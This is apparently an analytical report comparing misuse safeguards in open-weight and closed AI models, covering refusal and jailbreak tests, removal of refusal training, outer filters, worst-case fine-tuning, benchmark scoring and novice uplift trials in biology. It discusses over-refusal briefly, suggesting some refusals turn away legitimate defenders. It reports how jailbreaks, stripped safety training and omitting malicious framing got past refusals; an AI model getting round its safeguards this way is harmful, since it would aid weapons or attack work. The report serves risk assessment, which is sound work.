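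CAISI also tried public jailbreaks, which are widely shared prompts meant to get models to answer requests they would otherwise refuse. GLM-5.2 resisted them moderately well, and the jailbreaks often made its replies less detailed. A tester who counted only compliance could therefore record a successful jailbreak and miss that the reply had become less useful.

CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests and gave each a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because much security work is dual-use and a model's response to a neutral question would reveal little. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best against it. But the model never refused during ten practical tasks in which it had to build an attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with up to 300 turns per task.

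The two results are consistent because the 30 requests stated a bad purpose and the ten tasks, which a professional who tests software for weaknesses might also set, did not. CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent help with attacks "in the absence of overtly malicious framing". That matters for biology too, because someone planning a crime has every reason not to mention it. A refusal test made up entirely of requests that state a bad purpose will overstate how much protection a model gives against people who hide theirs.

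These samples are small. With 30 requests, one changed reply moves the score by more than three percentage points. A model that refused one in four tasks like the Chrome ones would still refuse none of ten about 6% of the time. The absence of refusals is good evidence that GLM-5.2 rarely refuses such work, but ten tasks of one type can't show how it treats other security work.

#### Why the open-weight figures are a lower bound

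CAISI measured how easily someone could misuse each model "through prompting alone" and calls the results a lower bound. People who have a model's weights can also remove its refusal training, and CAISI didn't test any model altered in this way. A determined user with GLM-5.2's weights could get answers at least as often as CAISI did, and probably much more often.

This is a lower bound on the models' willingness to answer, not on the harm they could cause. CAISI counted wrong answers along with right ones, and someone who gets an answer is still far from having a weapon. A model could answer every question in the set and still give a novice very little help.

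The biology set is also private, which keeps developers from training their models to pass it and keeps the questions from guiding someone who wants to build a weapon. But outsiders then can't check its quality for themselves. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* argues that secrecy in misuse testing generally may limit hazards but makes results harder to verify and compare. Outsiders can more easily trust a government body, which has no model to sell, than a developer.

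### SaferAI's finding of no refusals

In August 2026 SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, published test results in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos took the contrast to mean that safeguards matter as much as the model does.

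The most likely reason SaferAI's results differ from CAISI's is that the two groups asked for different things. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests and at least some biology questions. SaferAI's tasks measured ability, and GLM-5.2 performed only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on them. Ability tests tend to read like professional exercises because the tester wants the model to finish them. The ten Chrome tasks were the only part of CAISI's assessment that worked this way, and GLM-5.2 didn't refuse those either.

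The gap between the two testers' results in biology probably has the same cause, though this is less certain. An honest scientist might bring a dual-use task, whereas CAISI chose its questions because they were sensitive, so more of them probably resembled the requests Z.ai had trained its model to decline. GLM-5.2's refusal rate depends on the set of requests, so neither result is its overall rate.

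SaferAI's result for Claude may partly reflect excessive caution. If honest professionals also do the tasks on the hacking benchmark, a model that refuses nearly all of them is turning away defenders such as the staff at Hugging Face, who reportedly used GLM-5.2 instead. The benchmark has no legitimate requests for comparison, so it can't show how much of Claude's caution is warranted.

### Tech Against Terrorism's pilot

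Both of those evaluations concentrated on one Chinese model. Tech Against Terrorism, a London organisation that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, ran a broader test. On 1 July 2026, its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* announced the results of a pilot that put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 leading models. The prompts came from real terrorist use cases, so many concerned conventional attacks and only some concerned CBRN weapons. Each prompt was a single question in English, and the testers didn't follow up or retry after a refusal.

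| Result across all 27 models | Share |
|---|---|
| Full refusals | 57% of responses |
| Refusal followed by the content anyway ("hedged compliance") | 15% of responses |
| Responses with usable help beyond an easy web search | About a third |
| Refusals of requests about explosives | About 80% |
| Refusals of requests about improvised chemical weapons | About a third |

The second row shows how much the refusal rate depends on the grader. A grader that looked only at how each reply began would have counted those responses as refusals and reported a rate of 72% instead of 57%. The organisation warns that "a refusal rate is not a safety rating", since one detailed answer can matter more than many harmless ones.

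It calls the help in the third row "uplift", but uses the word more narrowly than studies with human participants do. The graders compared a model's text with what a web search would turn up. Nobody tried to use the answers, so the figure doesn't measure whether a person would have got further with them.

The most worrying result for CBRN risk is the difference between explosives and improvised chemical weapons. Tech Against Terrorism recommends that developers extend refusal training beyond "the most recognisable threats", which suggests that companies have trained their models mainly on the requests they expected. Models complied with between 17% and 42% of requests depending on the stated purpose, even though the technical content was the same. CAISI's hacking tests also suggest that many refusals depend on the user's stated purpose, which a model cannot check.

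#### The ranking of open and closed models

Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with a model from the Chinese company MiniMax close behind. Two models whose safety training had been removed by third parties ranked lowest, and two from the French company Mistral ranked level with them or just above. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that whether a model was open or closed "was not the dividing line".

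That conclusion is reasonable for models with their safeguards intact, but it rests on a sample of 23 open-weight models and only four closed ones. Each model gave about 90 responses on average. Even if those responses were independent, a refusal rate near 57% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus ten percentage points, so the order of closely ranked models means little. The gap between the best and worst models is harder to attribute to chance.

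Falcon3 may also rank high partly because it is small. Its largest version has about ten billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in the leading open-weight models, and small models know less. A test that grades how useful replies are can rank a model as safe because it refuses well or because it doesn't know much. If the model ranks well because it lacks knowledge, its result doesn't help predict how a more capable open-weight model will behave.

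Closed services also vary widely in how often they refuse. In a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, researchers posed as people planning violent attacks and asked ten popular chatbots for help. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported the results in March 2026. Companies ran all ten services and could have filtered them, but only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97%. The test covered violent attacks in general, so the percentages don't carry over to CBRN weapons, but they do show that a company can fully control access to its chatbot and still do little to block harmful requests.

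### The effect of outer filters

CAISI's biology result, which looks like the clearest evidence that closed models refuse more, compares models tested with different safeguards. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with system-level safeguards on, including filters for particular subjects where the developer used them. It tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without any added filter, because that is how they would run for someone hosting them independently.

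Suppose an open-weight model and a closed model have identical refusal training, and each refuses 70 of 100 dangerous requests. If a filter around the closed model blocks 24 of the remaining 30, its refusal rate rises to 94%, while the open-weight model's stays at 70%. CAISI evidently expects filters to have an effect like this, since it switched them off for its capability tests to reduce refusals. It didn't publish refusal rates with the filters off, so readers can't tell from the assessment how much of the American models' refusal rate comes from training.

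| What the tester runs | Safeguards working | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model as the public gets it | Refusal training and filters | American models answered the fewest sensitive biology questions (CAISI) |
| Closed model with filters off | Refusal training | No refusal rate (CAISI used this version to test ability) |
| Open-weight model, self-hosted and unchanged | Refusal training | GLM-5.2 answered more biology questions than the American models (CAISI) |
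| Open-weight model with refusal training removed | None | Two models complied with 89% and 100% of requests (Tech Against Terrorism) |

CAISI's choice to compare the first and third rows was sensible for judging what a person gains by downloading GLM-5.2 instead of opening an account with Anthropic. Avoiding the filters is part of that gain. Judging whether Z.ai trains its models as carefully as Anthropic does would require comparing the second row with the third, but the numbers for that don't exist.

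The same caution applies to Anthropic's hacking tests, in which Fasano and colleagues compared the newer GLM-5.3 with Claude models that had their safeguards in place.

A hosted open-weight model belongs somewhere between the first and third rows, because the host can add filters. CAISI downloaded the weights and didn't test hosted services, which it notes might have given different results, especially on safeguards. In August, Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight filter that screens text and images against rules written in plain language, The Next Web reported. For a fairer comparison, testers could run every model with and without such a filter to measure how much of the difference comes from training.

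Filters also have faults. The research nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that work across many kinds of request) for two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developer of a closed model can at least fix such faults later, but a refusal rate measured on a single day doesn't reflect that advantage.

Falcon3's high ranking and the low ranking of Mistral's models suggest that the choice of developer can matter more than whether the weights are public when people use a model unmodified. If someone uses a copy without its refusal training, the quality of its answers matters instead.

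## What open models know and what they can find by searching

Once a user has removed a model's refusals, the help they can get depends on what the model knows and what it can look up. On written biology tests, the leading open-weight models of late 2026 score close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from that spring and above o3, a closed model that OpenAI placed a little below its danger threshold in 2025. These scores are good evidence that the models have the knowledge, but weaker evidence that a person could use it to make anything.

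### How testers measure hazardous knowledge

Multiple-choice tests are the easiest to run. One of them, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), covers biology, chemistry and hacking. Researchers have used it to check methods for removing hazardous knowledge from a model, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). A model can pass such a test by recognising the right answer in a list, which is easier than producing it without one.

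The questions in troubleshooting tests are closer to what a person in a laboratory would ask. The tester describes a procedure that went wrong, and the model has to find the mistake. ProtocolQA uses published procedures with errors added. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions about practical virology, many of them with images. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists the VCT among the most common public tests. The answers to VCT questions are not meant to be on the internet. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

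That low score partly reflects the marking. SecureBio's multiple-response tests give credit only when a model or person selects all the correct answers, so a modest gap in knowledge can produce a wide gap in scores. Suppose a question has five statements (an invented number) and mistakes are independent. An expert who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time would get the whole question right 22% of the time, while a model that is correct on 88% of statements would score 53%.

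Expert baselines also depend on whether the tester uses an individual expert's score or the group's most common answer. On one OpenAI test, a PhD scientist at the 80th percentile scored 63%, but the most common answer among the experts was right 80% of the time, because voting cancels out some individual errors. If a model scores between those two figures, the company can truthfully report either that it beat the experts or that it fell short of them.

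Most of these tests use harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones. VCT, for example, leaves out overtly hazardous material. Testers can therefore recruit outside experts and publish results without circulating a guide to weapons, and few models refuse the questions. Testers reason that someone who can fix a failed harmless experiment has some of the skill needed for a harmful one. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that nobody has established how well scores on written tests predict laboratory performance, and that developers can inflate scores by training on similar questions. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, which a written test can't measure.

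### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI's August 2025 release of gpt-oss came with the fullest public test of how dangerous someone could make an open-weight model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, argued that earlier open releases had mainly reported refusal rates, which describe only the version that the developer publishes. They wanted to know what a determined attacker could get out of gpt-oss. So they removed its refusals, trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, and gave it a web browser. (They trained a second version for hacking.)

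Their imagined attacker knows machine learning well and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. Few terrorists fit that description, but an attacker with fewer resources could download a version that someone else had trained, which is one reason to test the worst case.

The researchers compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. The table combines their results with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

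| Test | Task | Expert score | Specially trained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Write detailed answers about stages of a biological attack | About 20% | Above experts |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on what practitioners know | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (group answer) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in published procedures | 42% (median), 54% (higher bar) | Below both |
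| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in procedures that are not online | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

OpenAI's released version of gpt-oss scored about zero on the long-form questions because it refused them. The specially trained version beat the experts on the same test, so the released version's score considerably understated the model's ability. On the other three tests, gpt-oss rarely refused, and its weakness was troubleshooting experiments.

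The trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. In SecureBio's outside tests, the two models scored about the same on average, but according to OpenAI's summary, SecureBio judged that gpt-oss remained below o3 overall in reliability and depth.

The comparison with open models was closer. The trained gpt-oss roughly matched Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly beat DeepSeek R1 on ProtocolQA, and was within the margin of error of all three open models on the long-form questions. It clearly led them only on TroubleshootingBench. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already public but would not advance that capability substantially. They originally said that these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the version published at the machine-learning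 conference ICLR (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2026), they say instead that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" was limited.

The researchers gave only their own model the special training, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with the others. This strengthens their main conclusion, because equally thorough training would probably have narrowed gpt-oss's lead. But the study doesn't show how capable the best open model of mid-2025 could become. The researchers also note that their training sets were small and that they didn't try putting back the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out of the original training text.

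#### An unpublished threshold

OpenAI calls a model's biological capability "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get otherwise. Its internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss stayed below this level even after the special training. One main reason was that gpt-oss generally scored below o3, which OpenAI had also judged to be below High.

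Ryan Greenblatt, who had earlier estimated the deaths that open release might cause, accepted that gpt-oss was little better than other open models, but not that OpenAI's tests ruled out High capability. He put the chance that gpt-oss would in hindsight meet OpenAI's definition of High at about 25%, and the chance for o3 at 35%. If o3 may already have met the definition, scoring below o3 is poor evidence that gpt-oss does not. He also thought OpenAI had put only low to moderate effort into drawing out the model's biological ability. He guessed that the release would cause about 2,000 additional deaths in expectation, but he tentatively supported it, largely for the sake of safety research.

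OpenAI had given outside reviewers a chance to raise similar doubts before the release. One was METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) lists 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model High and for the reasoning behind them. OpenAI first answered that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. This partly answers Greenblatt, since a threshold fixed in advance is harder to change to suit the results, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is set at the right level. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI did not ask it to judge whether releasing the model was wise.

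A reader who replied to Greenblatt thought he was overestimating gpt-oss. The reader argued that OpenAI had trained the model to do well on benchmarks and that it invented facts so often that it was nearly useless. Greenblatt agreed that the model might be much less capable than it looked. OpenAI's own figures lend some support to the claim about invented facts. Without internet access, gpt-oss answered 17% of 4,000 short factual questions correctly and 78% wrongly. None of this shows how accurate the model is when it can check its facts online.

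### What a search tool adds

A model recalls widely repeated facts from its weights much more reliably than obscure ones. Search helps with the obscure ones, and OpenAI reports that browsing tends to reduce invented answers. Wallace and colleagues found that most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from removing its refusals and letting it browse. Browsing hardly helped with hacking. The model didn't try to search in 74% of attempts, and it found something useful by searching in only 4%. Most of its hacking failures came from poor planning and clumsy use of tools, which browsing does little to correct.

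Even in biology, browsing did not bring gpt-oss up to expert level at finding faults in procedures. OpenAI had blocked websites that might contain the answers, and the procedures in TroubleshootingBench weren't online. Real laboratory problems are often similar. A search engine can return the standard procedure and several papers on common mistakes, but there may be no page about the user's particular failure, so the model has to work out the cause from what the user tells it.

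When a page does contain the answer, even a small model can use it. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) gave five small open-weight models 346 harmful questions about crime, self-harm, weapons and other subjects. The models answered first from memory, then with documents that included a Wikipedia page containing the answer, and then with pages on the same topic that did not contain it. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly.

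| Model | From memory | With the page that holds the answer | With related pages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% |
| Ministral 3 (8 billion) | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% |

These models are far smaller than the leading open-weight ones, and some run on a good home computer. So for facts already on a public page, a model's size matters much less than whether it finds the right page. Three of the five models were less accurate when given related pages that lacked the answer than when answering from memory, perhaps because a model that has been given documents tends to rely on them rather than on its memory.

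Training models to refuse still had some effect. Phi-4 was the best of the five models at using documents to answer harmless questions, at 91.9%, but it gave the fewest correct answers to harmful ones.

The experiment is weak evidence about CBRN risk for two reasons. Only 32 of the 346 questions concerned chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and only five of those were biological. More importantly, Indira Saravanan and Fraser gave each model the relevant Wikipedia page, which a person could simply read. They deliberately did not test searching for scattered sources, where a model could save a person more effort. They also tested no closed models because the questions would have broken the companies' terms of service, so the results can't show whether closed models with search are more careful.

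### How far open models trail closed ones

The models in OpenAI's 2025 study are now several generations old. Later estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones (the capability lag) range from three to seven months.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
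| Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | About 3 months |

*BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for refusals in biology, cites the Epoch AI figure, but none of the four estimates measures biology. AISI, the British institute, had found a lag in hacking of six to ten months through most of 2025, so that gap has narrowed. It warns that its results don't support inferences about other capabilities.

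The lag also depended on task length. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier on short hacking tasks, but only one released almost seven months earlier on a simulated 32-step attack. AISI regards the second comparison as weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. If biology follows the same pattern, question sets will understate how far open models lag behind closed ones at coaching someone in a laboratory for weeks.

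CAISI, the American centre, combined results from hacking, software, science and mathematics and found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed similarly to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The science results come from two public tests that mix biology with physics and chemistry. On the better-known test, GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. On a private software test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Software and science are different subjects, but the wider gap on the private test is a reason to be suspicious of close scores on public tests, whose questions may have been in the models' training data.

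Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it above GLM-5.2 and well below the leading American models. Again, the comparison covered only hacking.

#### Scores in biology

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides some direct evidence about biology. It was published in November with the company's open-weight model, Beam, and includes several competitors' scores on SecureBio's tests. Reflection AI has an interest in promoting Beam. SecureBio itself tested an early version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with OpenAI's biology filter switched off. The second test in the table, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), asks practical questions about viruses that experts consider especially open to misuse.

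| Model | Access | VCT | HPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | Closed | 43.8% | – |
| GPT-5.5, early version | Closed | 52.0% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 52% | – |
| Beam | Open-weight | 52% | – |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 50.5% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | – | 60.7% |

The o3 score comes from *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, which also reports that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their specialties.

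The VCT column probably understates the lag between open and closed models. It implies no lag, since DeepSeek V4 Pro came out at about the time SecureBio was testing GPT-5.5, but every other estimate finds a gap of months. SecureBio's score for GPT-5.5 covers the full test, including images, but a text-only version also exists, and different testers may have used different questions or settings. HPCT has no images, so its scores are easier to compare, and on that test the open models are four or five points behind. Public testing of GLM-5.3, which succeeded GLM-5.2 in August, has focused on hacking.

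### Whether open models have reached OpenAI's High level

OpenAI first treated one of its models as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent. Open-weight models have probably reached that level on written tests since then. METR described o3, ChatGPT Agent's predecessor, as close to the threshold, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, Beam and Kimi K3 all score seven or eight points above o3 on VCT. Differences in how testers ran VCT could explain some of that lead, but probably not all of it, given how much else has improved since then.

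The argument is less direct for GLM-5.2. In CAISI's comparison, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 overall, and GPT-5.2 came out five months after ChatGPT Agent. But CAISI compared general ability and did not test hazardous biological knowledge. GLM-5.2's score on HPCT supports the same conclusion more directly, although it comes from a different tester.

Scores on written tests cannot show whether a model meets the rest of OpenAI's definition, which is about what a novice can do with the model's help. ProtocolQA was the only one of the four tests in OpenAI's usual biology set on which o3 had not outscored the experts, and o3 also fell short on TroubleshootingBench. Kimi K3's scores on those two tests would be more informative than another point or two on VCT. OpenAI's category also covers chemical weapons, but VCT and HPCT test only biology.

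In 2025, several companies added safeguards to their closed models because they could not rule out that the models would give novices serious help. By the same standard, it would be hard to justify treating Kimi K3 as safe on the present evidence.

### Comparing each release only with the last

Suppose a rule lets developers publish any model that scores no more than five points above the best open model on a biology test, and the best open model scores 40%. A developer publishes one that scores 43%. The next scores 46%, and after ten releases the best open model scores 70%. Every release met the rule, though together they raised the top score by 30 points. If the rule had kept 40% as its baseline, it would have stopped the second release.

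Measurement error makes the problem worse. Wallace and colleagues note that some of their scores had margins of error several points wide. A careful tester could therefore report no clear difference at each of the ten steps, even though the total difference of 30 points is too large to be chance.

When OpenAI began testing gpt-oss, its main comparison was DeepSeek R1, then the best open model. On SecureBio's tests, the specially trained gpt-oss scored three to five points higher. OpenAI added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking to the comparison when they came out. They were close enough to gpt-oss for OpenAI to conclude that releasing it would not significantly advance what open models could do. The model was as capable as before, but its marginal risk had fallen because two other companies had released theirs. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a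 series of releases could reach High or beyond "without any clear step change".

Several writers on AI policy make the same objection. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. Measured against the second baseline, every new model can look safe even as the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this gradual increase to boiling a frog. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes the strongest position on open weights, rejecting any policy that makes a release depend on comparison with the developer's previous open release.

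The moving baseline is defensible because, if a model that scores 67% is already public, a developer who holds back one that scores 70% denies an attacker only the extra three points. The industry's Frontier Model Forum points out that fixed standards could put developers at a disadvantage while others proceed with weaker safeguards, though it also warns that moving standards may allow "risk creep". The latest open model is the right comparison for a single company deciding about a single model, but not for a government or the industry as a whole, which could have stopped at an earlier step.

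The objection is weaker for weapons information when companies publish models with roughly the same capability, because an attacker who has one gains little from the others. The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* reasons that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%. That is right if each company builds on the last one's advance, but not if all ten models give an attacker roughly the same help. Accidents, however, are likely to grow with the number of users, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Test scores also don't measure danger directly. A rise from 40% to 70% might make no practical difference, or it might include the point at which a novice's experiments start to work.

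Developers can avoid most of the problem by reporting two comparisons, one with the best open model and one with a limit that stays fixed when competitors release new models. OpenAI made both for gpt-oss. Outsiders can examine the first comparison, but they can't check the second while OpenAI keeps its thresholds for High capability private.

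## Whether a model helps people more than the internet does

In trials with AI models from 2025, novices with a model did much better on written biology problems than those with only the internet. In a real laboratory, the advantage was small and uncertain. None of the trials described here compares a current open-weight model with the internet alone, so the evidence about today's open models is indirect.

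The 2024 studies by RAND and OpenAI found that models gave no significant benefit over the internet, but they are now mainly of historical interest. RAND's study had only 15 teams and used models from the summer of 2023. Later researchers have used better models, more people and harder tasks.

### How an uplift study works

In the basic design, researchers give two groups the same task, let one use a model, and compare the results. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the participants, the comparison group, the task, the graders and the rule for deciding what counts as uplift.

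Studies define "novice" differently. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. Half of them came from biological fields, so they may have known the subject despite their lack of laboratory experience. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, set both a minimum and a maximum level of training. For biology, participants needed at least one college course in a relevant life science but could not have finished a degree in the field. They reasoned that someone with no training couldn't act on a model's advice, while an expert might not need it.

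A study of novices may miss the people a model would help most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

The comparison group should have everything the other group has except the model. That has become harder to arrange, because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on both the devices and the network, and let the internet group read discussion forums but not post questions. Even so, four of the 76 people in that group later said they had occasionally used AI to help with the study. Leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. This kind of AI use makes a model look less useful than it is, because the comparison group gets some of the same help.

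Researchers give participants tasks that range from answering a question to writing a plan to doing laboratory work. Laboratory work is the most realistic but also the most expensive, and no ethical study can let people build a weapon. Researchers therefore use harmless substitutes, or ask for a written plan and have experts estimate whether it would work.

Graders should not know which participants had a model. In the laboratory trial, couriers with no part in the grading collected the samples, and staff mixed the two groups' samples before testing them. Participants went by nicknames such as "Wise Wolf". Gupta and colleagues had to remove phrases like "the LLM told me" from written plans before experts read them.

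Researchers also need to fix their decision rule before they see the results. If they make 20 independent comparisons and the model has no effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. Registering the main measure in advance stops them from choosing a significant comparison as the main one afterwards.

Researchers also choose whether to leave the model's safeguards on. Testing with safeguards measures what a closed service gives the public, while testing without them comes closer to measuring what a determined person could get from downloaded weights.

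### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the largest published laboratory trial of this kind, at a site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the assignment, so the trial measured the effect of access more than that of training.

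Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks, from accurate pipetting to producing a virus used in research. Together, the tasks represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and participants chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether participants completed the three core tasks.

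| Measure | Internet only | Internet and models | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. The trial found no statistically significant gain on its main measure. The P value for regular attenders is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but this is one of many comparisons.

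Almost everybody in the trial failed, so it doesn't show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% with the internet and 40% with models. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. Its results are consistent with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

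The model group did better on some other measures. Among people who succeeded at growing cells, those with models did so about six days sooner, by the researchers' estimate, and with fewer attempts. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. In a statistical analysis that pooled all five tasks, the model group's estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure.

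The models helped most when a participant needed step-by-step instructions. They did badly when the work required analysing genetic sequences and choosing matching materials, and often recommended the wrong ones. Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the requests were no more likely to be correct.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think the models had helped them less, while people without models became more convinced that they were missing out. Heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter users. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, so some of the models' ability probably went unused.

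A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and did each task separately rather than as part of one project. But an attacker might also have more time than the trial's eight weeks, and much better models. The trial's models included o3, which several open-weight models now outscore on virology questions. Anyone can download a model that probably contains at least as much virology knowledge as some of those in the trial, though nobody has shown that it would be better at guiding people through laboratory work.

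### 57 novices at a computer

The results were much more striking for tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants had either ordinary internet search or a choice of several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

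| Test | Internet only | With models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| One biology coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long-form virology problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was the long-form problem, for which the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues think this spared participants a literature search that a model could have done for them. Novices with models also beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, but the experts worked without models and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't mean the novices had become better virologists.

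Zhang and colleagues' headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the change in accuracy. At 5% accuracy, a person gets one answer right for every 19 wrong, which is odds of about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, or 18% accuracy. That fits their own estimate of a rise from about 5% to over 17%. Accuracy therefore rose to roughly three and a half times its starting level, which is still a very large gain.

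The models often scored higher on their own than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology, the models alone scored 49.2%, experts 32.5%, and novices using the models 25.3%. Some participants evidently didn't get the model's best answer, or got it and didn't trust it. Novices who learned to rely on the models more might gain more than this study measured.

Novices might also learn to trust a model too much. Participants in both groups were overconfident, and when novices with models said they were certain of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. A confident wrong answer that loses a mark on a test can waste a week in a laboratory.

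About 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the safeguards barely hinder misuse. That conclusion seems too strong, because some of the tests use harmless questions that models rarely refuse.

Some comparisons also involved few people. Ten participants without a science background did most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, and each typically did a single long task. Participants knew whether they were allowed to use models, and the researchers couldn't completely rule out that some used one when they weren't.

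### Why both results can be right

Both studies used models from about the same period and compared them with internet search, so neither the age of the models nor a weaker comparison group explains the difference.

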